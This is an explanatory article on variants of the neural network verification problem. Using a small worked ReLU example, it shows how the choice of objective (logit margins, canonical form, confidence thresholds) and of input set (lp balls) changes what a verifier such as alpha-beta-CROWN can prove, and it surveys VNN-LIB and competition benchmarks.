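# Variants of the neural network verification problem: the choice of objective function and of input set

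## What does a neural network verifier ask?

Neural network verification is the study of how to prove statements about the outputs of a trained neural network. Ordinary testing runs the network on a list of inputs and checks the answers one at a time. A verifier takes a set of inputs, usually an infinite one, and tries to prove that some property of the outputs holds for every input in the set. If the property is false, a good verifier returns an input that violates it.

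Much of the research concerns image classifiers. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make even a very accurate classifier give the wrong label. Attacking a network with such changes is a weak way to show that it is safe, because it may withstand one attack and still fail against a stronger one (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018, *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*). A proof covers every attack inside the input set. The benchmarks in the field's annual competition also include networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, detect malware and predict when a machine part will wear out (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

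A verifier receives a *query*, which consists of a network, a set of inputs, and a property that the outputs should have. Even when the network is fixed, whoever writes the query has to choose the input set and the property. Both choices affect the answer, and a network small enough to work through by hand shows how.

### A small network

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. In the notation of the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), each layer computes σ(Wz + b), where z is the output of the previous layer, W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a vector of learned constants, and σ is an activation function applied to each entry separately. The most important activation here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The input to a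 ReLU is called its pre-activation. The last layer of a classifier usually has no activation and outputs one raw score, or *logit*, per class. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

The running example has two inputs, x1 and x2, one hidden layer with two ReLUs, and three classes called A, B and C:

u = x1 + x2, h1 = ReLU(u), h2 = ReLU(−u)

A = 1.5 + h1, B = 2h1 + h2, C = h2 − 1

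At the input (0, 0) both hidden values are zero, so the logits are 1.5, 0 and −1, and the network predicts A. For other inputs it helps to notice that h1 + h2 is always |u| and h1 − h2 is always u. Subtracting the logits then gives

A − B = 1.5 − |u|

A − C = 2.5 + u

Differences like these are called *margins*. Each is the logit of the class that should have the highest logit minus the logit of one other class. A's logit is higher than B's when u is strictly between −1.5 and 1.5, and higher than C's when u is above −2.5.

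### The query as a minimum

Liu and colleagues define the general problem as checking whether every input x in a set S gives an output f(x) in a set Y. For a classifier that should keep predicting class A, the set Y contains every output in which A has the largest logit.

Most verifiers turn this into a question about a single number. They take a function g of the outputs, the *objective*, which is positive exactly when the property holds, and study

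the minimum of g(f(x)) over all x in S.

If the minimum is positive, the property holds throughout S, and a proof of that fact is a *certificate*. If the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a *counterexample*. The exact value matters much less than which side of zero it falls on, and De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, accordingly describe verification as finding the sign of the minimum. (Some papers use the mirror image. Dvijotham and colleagues maximise the violation of the property and check that it stays below zero.)

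Class A has two rivals, B and C, so the usual approach is to minimise the margins A − B and A − C separately over the input set, and to conclude that A always has the highest logit only if both minima are positive. Each margin is a linear function of the logits, so *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) folds it into the network's last layer and writes the problem as minimising f(x).

Queries are usually written in the standard file format, VNN-LIB, which lists constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives short examples. The competition reads these constraints as the description of a counterexample. For the small network, a file might specify that x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1 and that B ≥ A or C ≥ A. A verifier answers "sat" (satisfiable) if it finds such an input and "unsat" if it proves that none exists, so "unsat" means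 that the desired property holds.

### The same network on three input sets

The most common input set contains every input close to one chosen input, called the centre. The usual measures of distance are the lp norms. The l-infinity distance between two inputs is the largest change in any coordinate, the l2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the l1 distance is the sum of the changes over all coordinates. An *lp ball* of radius r contains all inputs within lp distance r of the centre. In two dimensions, the l-infinity ball is a square, the l2 ball is a disc and the l1 ball is a diamond.

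With centre (0, 0) and radius 1, the three input sets are a square, a disc and a diamond. The small network depends on its inputs only through u = x1 + x2, so we only need to find the range of u. On the square, the maximum of u is 2, at the corner (1, 1). On the disc, u is largest when x1 and x2 are both about 0.707, which gives u ≈ 1.414. On the diamond, |x1| + |x2| is at most 1, so u is at most 1. All three sets are symmetric about the origin, so the minimum of u on each is the negative of its maximum.

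| Input set, radius 1 | Range of u | Smallest A − B | Smallest A − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity ball (square) | −2 to 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| l2 ball (disc) | −1.414 to 1.414 | 0.086 | 1.086 |
| l1 ball (diamond) | −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

On the square, the claim "A always wins" is false, because at (1, 1) the logits are 3.5, 4 and −1, so the network predicts B. The claim is true on the disc by a small margin and on the diamond by a larger one. Changing the objective can also change the result. If we only require A to beat C, the network can be certified on the square too. We can therefore answer "is this network robust at radius 1?" only after specifying both an input set and an objective.

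### Why the minimum is hard to find

The small network is easy because everything in it depends on one number, u. A real image classifier has thousands of inputs and often many thousands of ReLUs. A search that starts somewhere in S and moves downhill on the objective until it stops falling can stop at a point that is lowest only in its own neighbourhood. For a convex function on a convex set, any such point is lowest overall, but the objective for a network with ReLUs is generally not convex.

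The small network shows this. Its margin, 1.5 − |u|, peaks at u = 0 and falls on both sides. If we move the centre of the square to (0.5, 0.5), u ranges from −1 to 3. A downhill walk that starts at (−0.4, −0.4) then stops at the corner (−0.5, −0.5), where the margin of 0.5 looks safe. The true minimum is −1.5, at the opposite corner. Attackers use downhill walks to find counterexamples, but a walk that finds none does not prove that none exists.

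The difficulty comes from the ReLUs and would remain if S were as simple as a box. Each ReLU has two phases, off (output zero) and on (output equal to input). *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) shows that once every phase is fixed, checking a linear property is a linear program. This is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and only linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, and the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

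### Relaxing a ReLU

Verifiers avoid computing the exact minimum by solving a *relaxation*, an easier problem that replaces the network's exact behaviour with looser constraints that still allow everything the real network can do. The minimum over this larger set of possibilities cannot be higher than the true minimum, so it is a lower bound. If the lower bound is positive, the property holds.

For a single ReLU the standard choice is the triangle relaxation, which Ehlers uses. Suppose the verifier already knows that the pre-activation z lies between L and U. If L is zero or more, the ReLU is always on and its output h is just z. If U is zero or less, the ReLU is always off and h is zero. Neither case needs any approximation. The remaining case, L < 0 < U, is an *unstable* ReLU, and for it the relaxation keeps three inequalities:

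h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L)

On a plot of h against z, these constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (L, 0), (0, 0) and (U, U). The true ReLU runs along the two lower edges. The third edge joins (L, 0) to (U, U), and the region between it and the ReLU is the slack that the relaxation adds.

On the diamond, u lies between −1 and 1. The upper edges for the two hidden values are h1 ≤ (u + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − u)/2. These upper bounds sum to 1 for every u, so A − B = 1.5 − h1 − h2 is at least 0.5, which here is the exact minimum. In larger networks the slack usually adds up from layer to layer, and the bound falls below the true minimum. We can't fix this by tightening the triangle, because it is already the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of the ReLU. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) takes its title from the resulting limit on any method that relaxes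 each ReLU separately.

### Bound propagation

Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to get the values of L and U that the triangle requires. It starts with the range of each input and computes a range for each neuron from the ranges in the previous layer, but the resulting bounds can be very loose. On the diamond, x1 and x2 each range from −1 to 1, so interval arithmetic puts u between −2 and 2 and both h1 and h2 between 0 and 2. This gives A − B ≥ 1.5 − 2 − 2 = −2.5, while the true minimum is +0.5. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that x1 and x2 cannot both be 1 on the diamond, or that h1 and h2 cannot both be positive at the same input.

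Losses of this kind grow quickly with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split networks across two graphics processors and saved memory by using intervals for some of the intermediate bounds. The final bounds hardly changed on networks with two layers of 256 neurons, but they moved by about 2.5 to 5.6 with four layers and by more than 700 with six, which made the six-layer bounds useless for proving anything about a margin.

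*Bound propagation* in the stronger sense carries linear inequalities through the network. CROWN, the best-known method, starts from the objective and works backwards. At each unstable ReLU it needs one straight line below and one above. The line above is the triangle's upper edge. The line below is h ≥ αz for some slope α between 0 and 1. Where the objective rises with h the method substitutes the lower line, and where it falls with h the upper one. Once it has passed through all the layers, what remains is a single linear function of the input that lies below the objective everywhere in S:

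g(f(x)) ≥ a · x + c for all x in S.

The last step is to minimise a · x + c over S. On a box this is trivial, because the minimum has each input with a positive coefficient at its lower bound and each input with a negative coefficient at its upper bound (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). The other lp balls also have a short formula.

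The slope α makes more difference than one might expect. Take the objective A − C = 2.5 + h1 − h2 on the square, where u lies between −2 and 2. CROWN replaces h1 with αu and h2 with its upper edge, 1 − u/2, which gives

A − C ≥ 1.5 + (α + 0.5)u

and the smallest value of the right-hand side, at u = −2, is 0.5 − 2α. With α = 0 the bound is 0.5, which is exact, and the verifier has its certificate. With α = 1 the bound is −1.5 and the verifier has nothing, although neither the network nor the query has changed. A refinement called α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes step by step to push the bound up. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can waste time but cannot produce a false proof.

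In this procedure, the objective supplies the coefficients with which the backward pass begins. The input set matters at the end, when the verifier minimises a · x + c over it, and also earlier, because L and U for every hidden neuron depend on it. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, set the method up this way for any lp ball, but they report that tight bounds have been much harder to get on l2 balls than on l-infinity balls. Dvijotham and colleagues place even weaker conditions on the input set, requiring only that it be bounded and that linear functions be easy to optimise over it.

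### Branch and bound

A negative lower bound can mean either that the property is false or that the relaxation is too loose. *Branch and bound* resolves this by splitting the query into smaller ones. In the loop De Palma and colleagues describe, the verifier computes a lower bound on the minimum from a relaxation, and an upper bound by running the network on any input in S. The search ends with a proof if the lower bound is positive, or with a counterexample if the upper bound is negative. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem in two and repeats the procedure on each part. It can discard a part as soon as its lower bound is positive.

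The verifier can split the input set, which suits networks with few inputs, or it can split on the sign of a ReLU's input z, with z ≥ 0 in one part and z < 0 in the other. The ReLU is linear in each part, so it needs no relaxation there.

Interval arithmetic gave the inconclusive bound A − B ≥ −2.5 on the diamond, so we split on the sign of u. Where u ≥ 0, h2 is zero and h1 equals u, so the margin is 1.5 − u, which is at least 0.5. Where u < 0, the margin is 1.5 + u, which is also at least 0.5. Both bounds are positive, which completes the proof. The same split on the square gives a bound of −0.5 in each part. The network attains this bound at (1, 1), where the margin is exactly −0.5.

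One split was enough here because both ReLUs depend on u. In the worst case, the number of parts doubles with every unstable ReLU. In practice, performance depends heavily on splitting the right ReLUs first and processing many parts in parallel. Wang and colleagues included the split constraints directly in bound propagation, without a linear program for each part, which made verification up to a thousand times faster than the older approach on a common benchmark. Their method is the core of alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition.

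### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier that stops after computing a lower bound is *incomplete*. It may return "unknown", which doesn't indicate whether the property is true. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Branch and bound on the ReLUs is complete because, once it has split every unstable ReLU, no ReLUs are left to relax. Both kinds of verifier are meant to be *sound*, meaning they report a property as proved only if it is true.

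The 2026 competition gives some idea of how much completeness helps. One entry, SuperSimple, was a deliberately minimal baseline that ran a standard downhill attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, with no splitting. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, against 3,164 for the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN. In the breakdown by Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple's simple attack found 1,007 counterexamples to alpha-beta-CROWN's 1,182, but SuperSimple produced only 544 proofs, against 1,982. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in the proofs, although some of that gap has other causes: SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, the results list it on 17 benchmarks against 24 for alpha-beta-CROWN, and the designers of several benchmarks had already removed the instances that plain CROWN can prove.

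The condition "given enough time" also matters in practice. For one of the competition's benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 of them timed out. The classifier with the largest share of undecided queries had 14.3%. It classifies 85.4% of its test images correctly, and its *certified accuracy*, the share of images that it classifies correctly and for which the verifier also found a certificate, is 60.3%. If every undecided query were true, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%. The difference between 60.3% and 74.6% is due to the verifier's limits, not the network.

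A larger input set does not always make a query harder. The queries for the classifier with all those time-outs used l-infinity balls of radius 2/255, about two brightness steps per pixel. Only 1.3% of queries timed out for a classifier of the same design, trained on the same photographs but for balls four times as wide. The two networks are different, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the radius, but it shows that the size of the ball alone is a poor guide to how long a proof will take.

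## Why is the objective a difference of two logits?

A classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, so the prediction depends on how the logits compare, and we can infer little from the size of one logit alone. In the small network, A's logit is 1.5 + h1, which is at least 1.5 for every input. At the corner (1, 1) of the square it is 3.5, more than double its value at the centre, but the network predicts B there because B's logit has risen to 4. A proof that A's logit stays high would be correct but would not show that the network predicts A. Adding the same number to all three logits changes each of them but does not change the prediction, and a difference of two logits is the simplest quantity that such a shift does not affect.

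### One claim made of K − 1 inequalities

In a classifier with K classes, "the prediction stays A" means that A's logit is larger than each of the other K − 1. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) define robustness as requiring every margin of the reference class, meaning its logit minus another class's logit, to be positive at every input in the ball. The margins are linear in the logits and must all be positive at once, so the set of outputs that satisfy these inequalities is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it.

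A verifier searches for violations, though, and negating an "and" gives an "or". In the small network, an output is a violation if B ≥ A or C ≥ A. These outputs do not form a convex set. For example, the logits (1, 3, −3) and (1, −3, 3) are both violations, but their midpoint is (1, 0, 0), where A is largest. A linear program, like any convex problem, has a convex set of allowed points, so it cannot describe exactly the set of violations. Enlarging the set until it becomes convex doesn't help, since the smallest convex set that contains all the violations is the entire output space.

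De Palma and colleagues write the problem as a minimum over the inputs and, inside it, a minimum over the rival classes. Swapping the order of the two minimisations doesn't change the answer, so we can minimise A − B and A − C separately over the inputs and take the smaller result. Each of these two objectives is linear in the logits.

### Bounding the margin as one quantity

Bounding logits A and B separately can fail to prove that A always exceeds B, even when it does. On the diamond, where u lies between −1 and 1, the minimum of A is 1.5, which it takes wherever u is zero or negative. The maximum of B = 2h1 + h2 is 2, at u = 1. Subtracting gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 on the margin A − B, whose true minimum is 0.5. A tighter relaxation would not help, because both numbers are already exact. The bound is too low because it combines values from different inputs. At u = 1, where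 B reaches 2, A is 2.5.

The remedy is to make the margin itself the output of the network. The last layer computes Wh + b, with one row of W per class. Let c be the vector with +1 for the reference class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere. Then

A − B = c · (Wh + b) = (cᵀW)h + cᵀb.

A's row of W is (1, 0) and B's is (2, 1). Subtracting B's row from A's gives the merged row (−1, −1), and the margin is 1.5 − h1 − h2. The coefficient of h1 is −1 because A's h1 cancels part of B's 2h1. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes the same step as adding a final layer with one output and weights c. There is no activation between that layer and the old last layer, so the two can be multiplied into one.

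The table shows what merging gains on the diamond, for three ways of handling the hidden values.

| Bound on A − B | Interval arithmetic, h1 and h2 between 0 and 1 | Triangle relaxation | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B bounded separately, then subtracted | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| One merged quantity | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gain is 1 in every column. In interval arithmetic, if a hidden value ranges from 0 to U and enters the two logits with weights p and q of the same sign, merging raises the bound by U times the smaller of |p| and |q|. If the signs differ, merging doesn't change the bound. Here h1 contributes 1 × 1, and h2 contributes nothing because it does not appear in A. In a real classifier, every logit uses the same last hidden layer, often hundreds of values wide, so these small gains can add up to far more than the margin.

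### Nine rivals or 999

One margin query per rival means 9 queries for 10 classes and 999 for 1,000. Running time usually grows more slowly than the number of queries, because much of the work does not depend on the rival. The bounds L and U on each hidden neuron follow from the network and the input set, so a verifier can compute them once and reuse them. In their 2021 paper on branch and bound, De Palma and colleagues point out that these hidden bounds can easily become the bottleneck, since every neuron needs a lower and an upper one. A network with 10,000 hidden neurons needs 20,000 of them, and going from 10 classes to 1,000 adds 990 bounds at the output, an increase of about 5%.

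A single backward pass can also handle all the rivals. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) stacks the vectors c into a *specification matrix* with one row per rival, and a graphics processor can propagate all the rows backwards together. For the small network, the rows are (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1).

However, the 5% figure understates the extra work for the large classifier. Verifiers often use a fast method for the hidden bounds and a slower one for the output, so each of the 990 extra bounds may take far more computation than a hidden one. Slopes that α-CROWN has tuned for one rival may also work poorly for another. Branch and bound can add even more work, because each rival whose first bound is negative may need its own search.

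In many cases, only a few rivals need a tighter method than interval arithmetic. On the diamond, interval arithmetic gives the exact bound A − C ≥ 2.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, which proves that C cannot overtake A, so only B needs the triangle relaxation. Verification can also stop once it finds a counterexample for any rival, since one changed prediction refutes the claim.

A *targeted* query compares the reference class with one rival, so it needs only one query whether there are 10 classes or 1,000. It suits cases where one particular confusion would be dangerous, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. It does not check the other rivals. On the square, for example, the network passes the targeted query against C but still changes its prediction to B. Picking the target at random makes a network look safer than it is. If exactly one rival can overtake the reference class, a random target misses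 it 8 times out of 9 with 10 classes, and 998 times out of 999 with 1,000. An *untargeted* query covers all the rivals. With two classes there is only one rival, so the targeted and untargeted queries are the same.

### Turning a formula into one number

A claim that combines several inequalities can also be checked as a whole by adding layers to the network that compute its logic. *A Unified View* replaces an "or" between inequalities with a maximum, which is positive when at least one of its entries is, and an "and" with a minimum. Max-pooling units, which networks already use, compute a maximum, and negating their inputs and output gives a minimum. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) concludes that a few extra linear and max-pooling layers can express any Boolean formula over linear inequalities on the outputs. In this *canonical form* of a query,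 the extended network has a single output, and the property holds if that output is positive throughout the input set.

ReLUs are enough to build the extra layers, because min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q). For the small network this gives

min(A − B, A − C) = (A − B) − ReLU(C − B).

Merging helps here too. C − B equals −1 − 2h1, which is at most −1, so the new ReLU is always off and the minimum is A − B. B is therefore the closer rival at every input, and a verifier that establishes this can drop C. Without merging, interval arithmetic on the diamond only shows that C − B is at most 0, which leaves no margin.

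A minimum over K − 1 margins takes K − 2 pairwise comparisons, each with one new ReLU.

| Approach | 10 classes | 1,000 classes | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One margin query per rival | 9 queries | 999 queries | No rival overtakes |
| One targeted query | 1 query | 1 query | The named rival does not overtake |
| Canonical form | 1 query, 8 new ReLUs | 1 query, 998 new ReLUs | No rival overtakes |

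The single query in the last row does not necessarily take less computation, because the verifier must relax the new ReLUs like any others. Suppose two margins vary independently, each between 0.2 and 1.2. Bounding them separately gives a lower bound of 0.2 for each, which proves the property. In canonical form, the new ReLU receives their difference, which lies between −1 and 1. The upper edge of its triangle relaxation gives a lower bound equal to the average of the two margins minus 0.5, which can be as low as −0.3. The verifier then has to split on the new ReLU, which produces the same two margin queries it could have started with.

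Separate queries are therefore the safer default for a plain "and", but they can fail on a true property that contains an "or". Take the claim that, for every input in the square, the logits satisfy A > B or B ≥ 1. Separate queries for the two halves would both fail, because A > B is false at (1, 1) and B ≥ 1 is false at the centre, where B is 0. The claim is still true, because the combined objective, max(A − B, B − 1), has a positive minimum of 0.25, at u = −1.25. To prove it, a verifier needs either to handle the extra maximum or to split the input set into parts on each of which one half of the claim holds.

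Some verifiers use the canonical idea for everything. Agate, which David Shriver entered in the 2026 competition, combines the network and all the subproblems of a query into one model. Its last-place score of zero is poor evidence about the design, because Ladner and colleagues report that a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

### Ties

Expanding the diamond to radius 1.5 makes the minimum of the margin A − B exactly zero. At (1.5, 0) the logits are 3, 3 and −1, so A and B tie. The tie is a counterexample if the query is B ≥ A, but if the query is B > A, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

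The search is usually for an input where B ≥ A, so verifying the property means proving that A is strictly larger. This is the cautious choice because software has to break ties somehow, often by taking the first class in the list. It also suits linear programming, which uses non-strict inequalities. Conventions vary across papers and tools, however. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* requires a positive output in canonical form, while De Palma and colleagues in 2021 required only that it be zero or more. Agate's parser could not read strict inequalities at the time of the competition.

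A query can stay clear of the issue by demanding a gap. *Clip-and-Verify* gives the example of requiring the reference logit to exceed every rival by some m > 0, which only means subtracting m from each margin. On the diamond of radius 1, the small network passes with m = 0.4 and fails with m = 0.6. (Asking for a gap is already a mild demand for confidence, a subject for the next section.)

Near-ties cause trouble in practice because computers round numbers. Under the 2026 competition rules, a tool earns full points for a counterexample with a valid input even if the outputs miss the violation by up to 0.0001, but that counterexample cannot count against another tool that claims a proof.

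### How VNN-LIB writes the query

A VNN-LIB file describes the violation, so the "or" appears in it directly. In Roy and colleagues' example of the older version 1.0, the last line is `(assert (<= Y0 Y1))`. The comparison sign comes first, so the line means that output 0 is at most output 1. That is a targeted query, with a tie counting as a violation. For an untargeted query the competition requires an "or" over all the other classes. In version 2.0, after a line with the version number, the small network on the square looks like this:

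```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0]) (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

The first two assertions give the input set, and the third gives the violation. Outputs 0, 1 and 2 are A, B and C. The word `real` lets the verifier treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although a deployed network rounds. The grammar also has sums and products, so a file could describe the disc by asserting that the squares of the inputs sum to at most 1. A verifier need not support the whole grammar, so the standard defines named subsets that each tool can use to report what it accepts.

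Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB standard had no formal grammar, and tools came to accept incompatible dialects. It also assumed one network with one input and one output. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced its replacement on 14 December 2025. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and a mathematical definition of what each query means, and it allows several networks, several inputs and outputs, and conditions on hidden layers.

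Support for several networks matters most for the choice of objective. A file can declare the same network twice, with different inputs, and compare the outputs. This can express *monotonicity*, the property that raising an input never lowers the output. A file can also declare two networks with the same structure and different weights, for instance to check that compressing a network has not changed its answers. People used to do this by merging the models beforehand. Roy and colleagues object that merging prevents a verifier from sharing bounds between the copies, and that nobody deploys the merged model.

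Version 2.0 spread quickly. Every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a version 2.0 file, and four of the six in the extended track had only that version. Most tools could read most of the new files and used version 1.0 when a new file contained features they didn't support.

### What the competition benchmarks contain

The competition's benchmarks show which queries people write, or at least which ones they submit as tests. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in the extended track. The 2026 regular track has 24 benchmarks, made up of all 16 from the 2025 regular track, 7 promoted from the extended track and one new benchmark. The table groups most of them by output property.

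| Output property | Benchmarks in the 2026 regular track | Input sets |
|---|---|---|
| The label stays correct | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, ViT, VGGNet16, traffic signs, certified training, CORA, MetaRoom, distribution shift, safeNLP | Mostly l-infinity balls and other boxes around images; boxes of sentence encodings; images from a generative model |
| A number stays within limits | cGAN, LinearizeNN, ml4acopf, NN4Sys, Collins RUL, TLL | Ranges for between 1 and 800 inputs |
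| The output moves in the right direction | Parts of NN4Sys and Collins RUL | Ranges or shifts of selected inputs |
| A control system stays safe or stable | cersyve, LSNC-ReLU | The whole bounded state space; ring-shaped regions |
| At least one detection is right | YOLO | Bounded changes to an image |
| A logical formula has no solution | SAT ReLU | Each input between 0 and 1 |

The ten benchmarks in the first row contain 2,155 of the track's 3,373 instances, or 64%. Half of these come from safeNLP, which classifies sentences into two classes and so needs only one margin per instance. Without safeNLP, the share falls to 47%. Margins are still the most common objective, but a tool that handled only margins would be unable to attempt much of the competition.

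The image benchmarks leave little time for each rival class. A CIFAR-100 instance has a limit of about 100 seconds and 99 rivals, so a tool that checked them one after another would have about one second for each. TinyImageNet has the same limit and 199 rivals, which leaves about half a second. VGGNet16 classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and its 18 instances share six hours, which is 20 minutes per instance or 1.2 seconds per rival. Only a tool that shares work between rivals, or rules out most of them quickly, can finish within these limits.

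ACAS Xu, the aircraft benchmark, issues the advisory with the smallest output, so the difference is reversed, and a rival's score minus the reference score must stay positive. YOLO, an object detector, is a real example of the "or" property. It proposes five boxes in each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, 845 in all, and an instance holds if, at every input, at least one box still finds the object with enough confidence. That box may differ from one input to another, so the boxes can't be checked one at a time.

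Several designers used the canonical trick, moving part of the condition into the network, because the VNN-LIB file format could not express the condition they wanted to check. LinearizeNN checks that an aircraft controller stays close to a linear function of its input, so its designers added a connection that copies the input to the output, followed by a linear layer that does the comparison. The ml4acopf benchmark concerns electrical grids, whose rules involve sines and cosines. VNN-LIB does not support these functions, so the network itself computes how badly its proposed solution breaks each rule, and the query only compares the result with a tolerance.

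The input sets vary less than the properties, and most are boxes, even when they represent something more specific. MetaRoom is about a camera that moves slightly, but its instances give each pixel the range between the lowest and highest value it takes during the movement. The input sets in VGGNet16 range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. None of the benchmark descriptions from 2025 or 2026 specifies an l1 or l2 ball of pixels, so a tool's rank in the competition is weak evidence of how it would perform on one.

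## What else can a query ask of the outputs?

A margin query determines only which class scores highest. Users may also want to know how far the scores can move, how confident the network stays, or whether its mistakes are mild. Each question needs a different objective, and some objectives take far more computation to verify than a margin.

### Four definitions of robustness

In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) traced four of the several ways to train a robust network back to different properties. In the table, x̂ is the centre of the ball, x is any input in it, and f gives the outputs. The last column gives the result of testing each property on the small network over the diamond of radius 1, with A as the correct class.

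| Property | What must hold at every x in the ball | Small network on the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct class has the largest logit | Holds: the smallest margin is 0.5 |
| Strong classification robustness | The correct class has a probability above η | Holds for η = 0.52: the lowest probability is 0.547 |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ | Fails for δ = 0.75: logit B moves by 2 |
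| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖ | Holds for L = 2 |

The probabilities come from the *softmax* function, which replaces each logit y with e^y and divides by the sum of these values over all classes. A class's softmax probability is the network's *confidence* in that class. In the table, the size of an output change is the largest change in any logit, and the size of an input change is its l1 distance.

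Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, where ε is the radius, because no input in the ball is further than ε from the centre. The converse fails, since the outputs could jump by δ very close to the centre and then stay constant. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above 0.5, because two classes can't both have a probability above 0.5. With η = 0.4 the implication fails, because the correct class could have a probability of 0.42 and another class 0.5.

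In general, standard robustness and classification robustness do not imply each other. On the diamond, B's logit rises by 2 between the centre and (1, 0), which exceeds the table's limit of 0.75, but the small network still predicts A everywhere because A's logit rises too. The limit is half the central margin of 1.5. If no logit moves by more than δ, a margin can fall by at most 2δ, so standard robustness with any δ below 0.75 would guarantee the class. Standard robustness can also hold when the class changes. In the l1 ball of radius 0.2 around (0.7, 0.7), no logit moves by more than 0.4, so standard robustness holds with δ = 0.75. But A leads B by only 0.1 at the centre of this ball, and the prediction changes to B once u passes 1.5.

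Casadio and colleagues think classification robustness gives the wrong answer on uncertain images. If the probability of a "7" falls from 51% to 49%, the property fails although almost nothing has changed, but if it rises from 51% to 91%, the property holds. They therefore recommend avoiding both classification properties. Their objection is reasonable for data with many borderline images, but if software acts only on the label, the drop to 49% is the change that matters.

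If the change in output is measured by the largest change in any logit, standard robustness needs 2K linear objectives for K classes, because each logit has an upper and a lower limit. For ten classes, that makes 20 objectives, compared with 9 if the objectives are margins. Lipschitz robustness is harder to prove because its limit shrinks towards zero as x approaches the centre. At the centre, both sides of the inequality are zero, so the minimum of the objective is never positive. The verifier therefore has to accept a bound of exactly zero, and any slack in the relaxation can push the bound below zero.

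Casadio and colleagues tried to verify these properties for networks with 30 hidden neurons, on 200 test images per dataset, using l-infinity balls of radius 0.1, δ = 10 and L = 10. On pictures of clothing, a network trained for Lipschitz robustness satisfied standard robustness at every image but classification robustness at only 34% of them. On traffic signs, it was 97% for standard robustness and 4.5% for classification robustness. No network satisfied Lipschitz robustness at any image. The parameters explain much of this. With L = 10 and radius 0.1, Lipschitz robustness lets the outputs move by at most 1, which is ten times stricter than δ = 10. A limit of 10 on each logit does not guarantee that the class stays the same unless the margin at the centre of the ball is above 20.

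### How much margin guarantees a given confidence?

Let m_j be the margin of the reference class over rival j. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by e to the power of the reference logit gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−m_j)),

with one term in the sum for each of the K − 1 rivals. If every margin is at least m, every term is at most e^(−m), so the confidence is at least 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)). Setting this equal to a target t and solving for m gives

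m = log((K − 1)t / (1 − t)).

For ten classes and t = 0.9, m is log 81, or about 4.39, so a verifier can prove 90% confidence by subtracting 4.39 from each margin and running the usual nine queries. The network and the number of queries stay the same, but the stricter condition may be harder to prove, or false. For 1,000 classes and the same t, m is about 9.10.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it allows for the worst case in which all nine rivals tie for second place. If one rival is close and the others are far behind, a margin just over log(t / (1 − t)) = log 9 ≈ 2.20 is enough. Below 2.20 the confidence is under 90%, and between 2.20 and 4.39 the smallest margin alone doesn't determine whether it reaches 90%. This gap is log(K − 1) wide for every t, so it grows to 6.91 with 1,000 classes. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*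 (2024) uses the same two bounds on the softmax.

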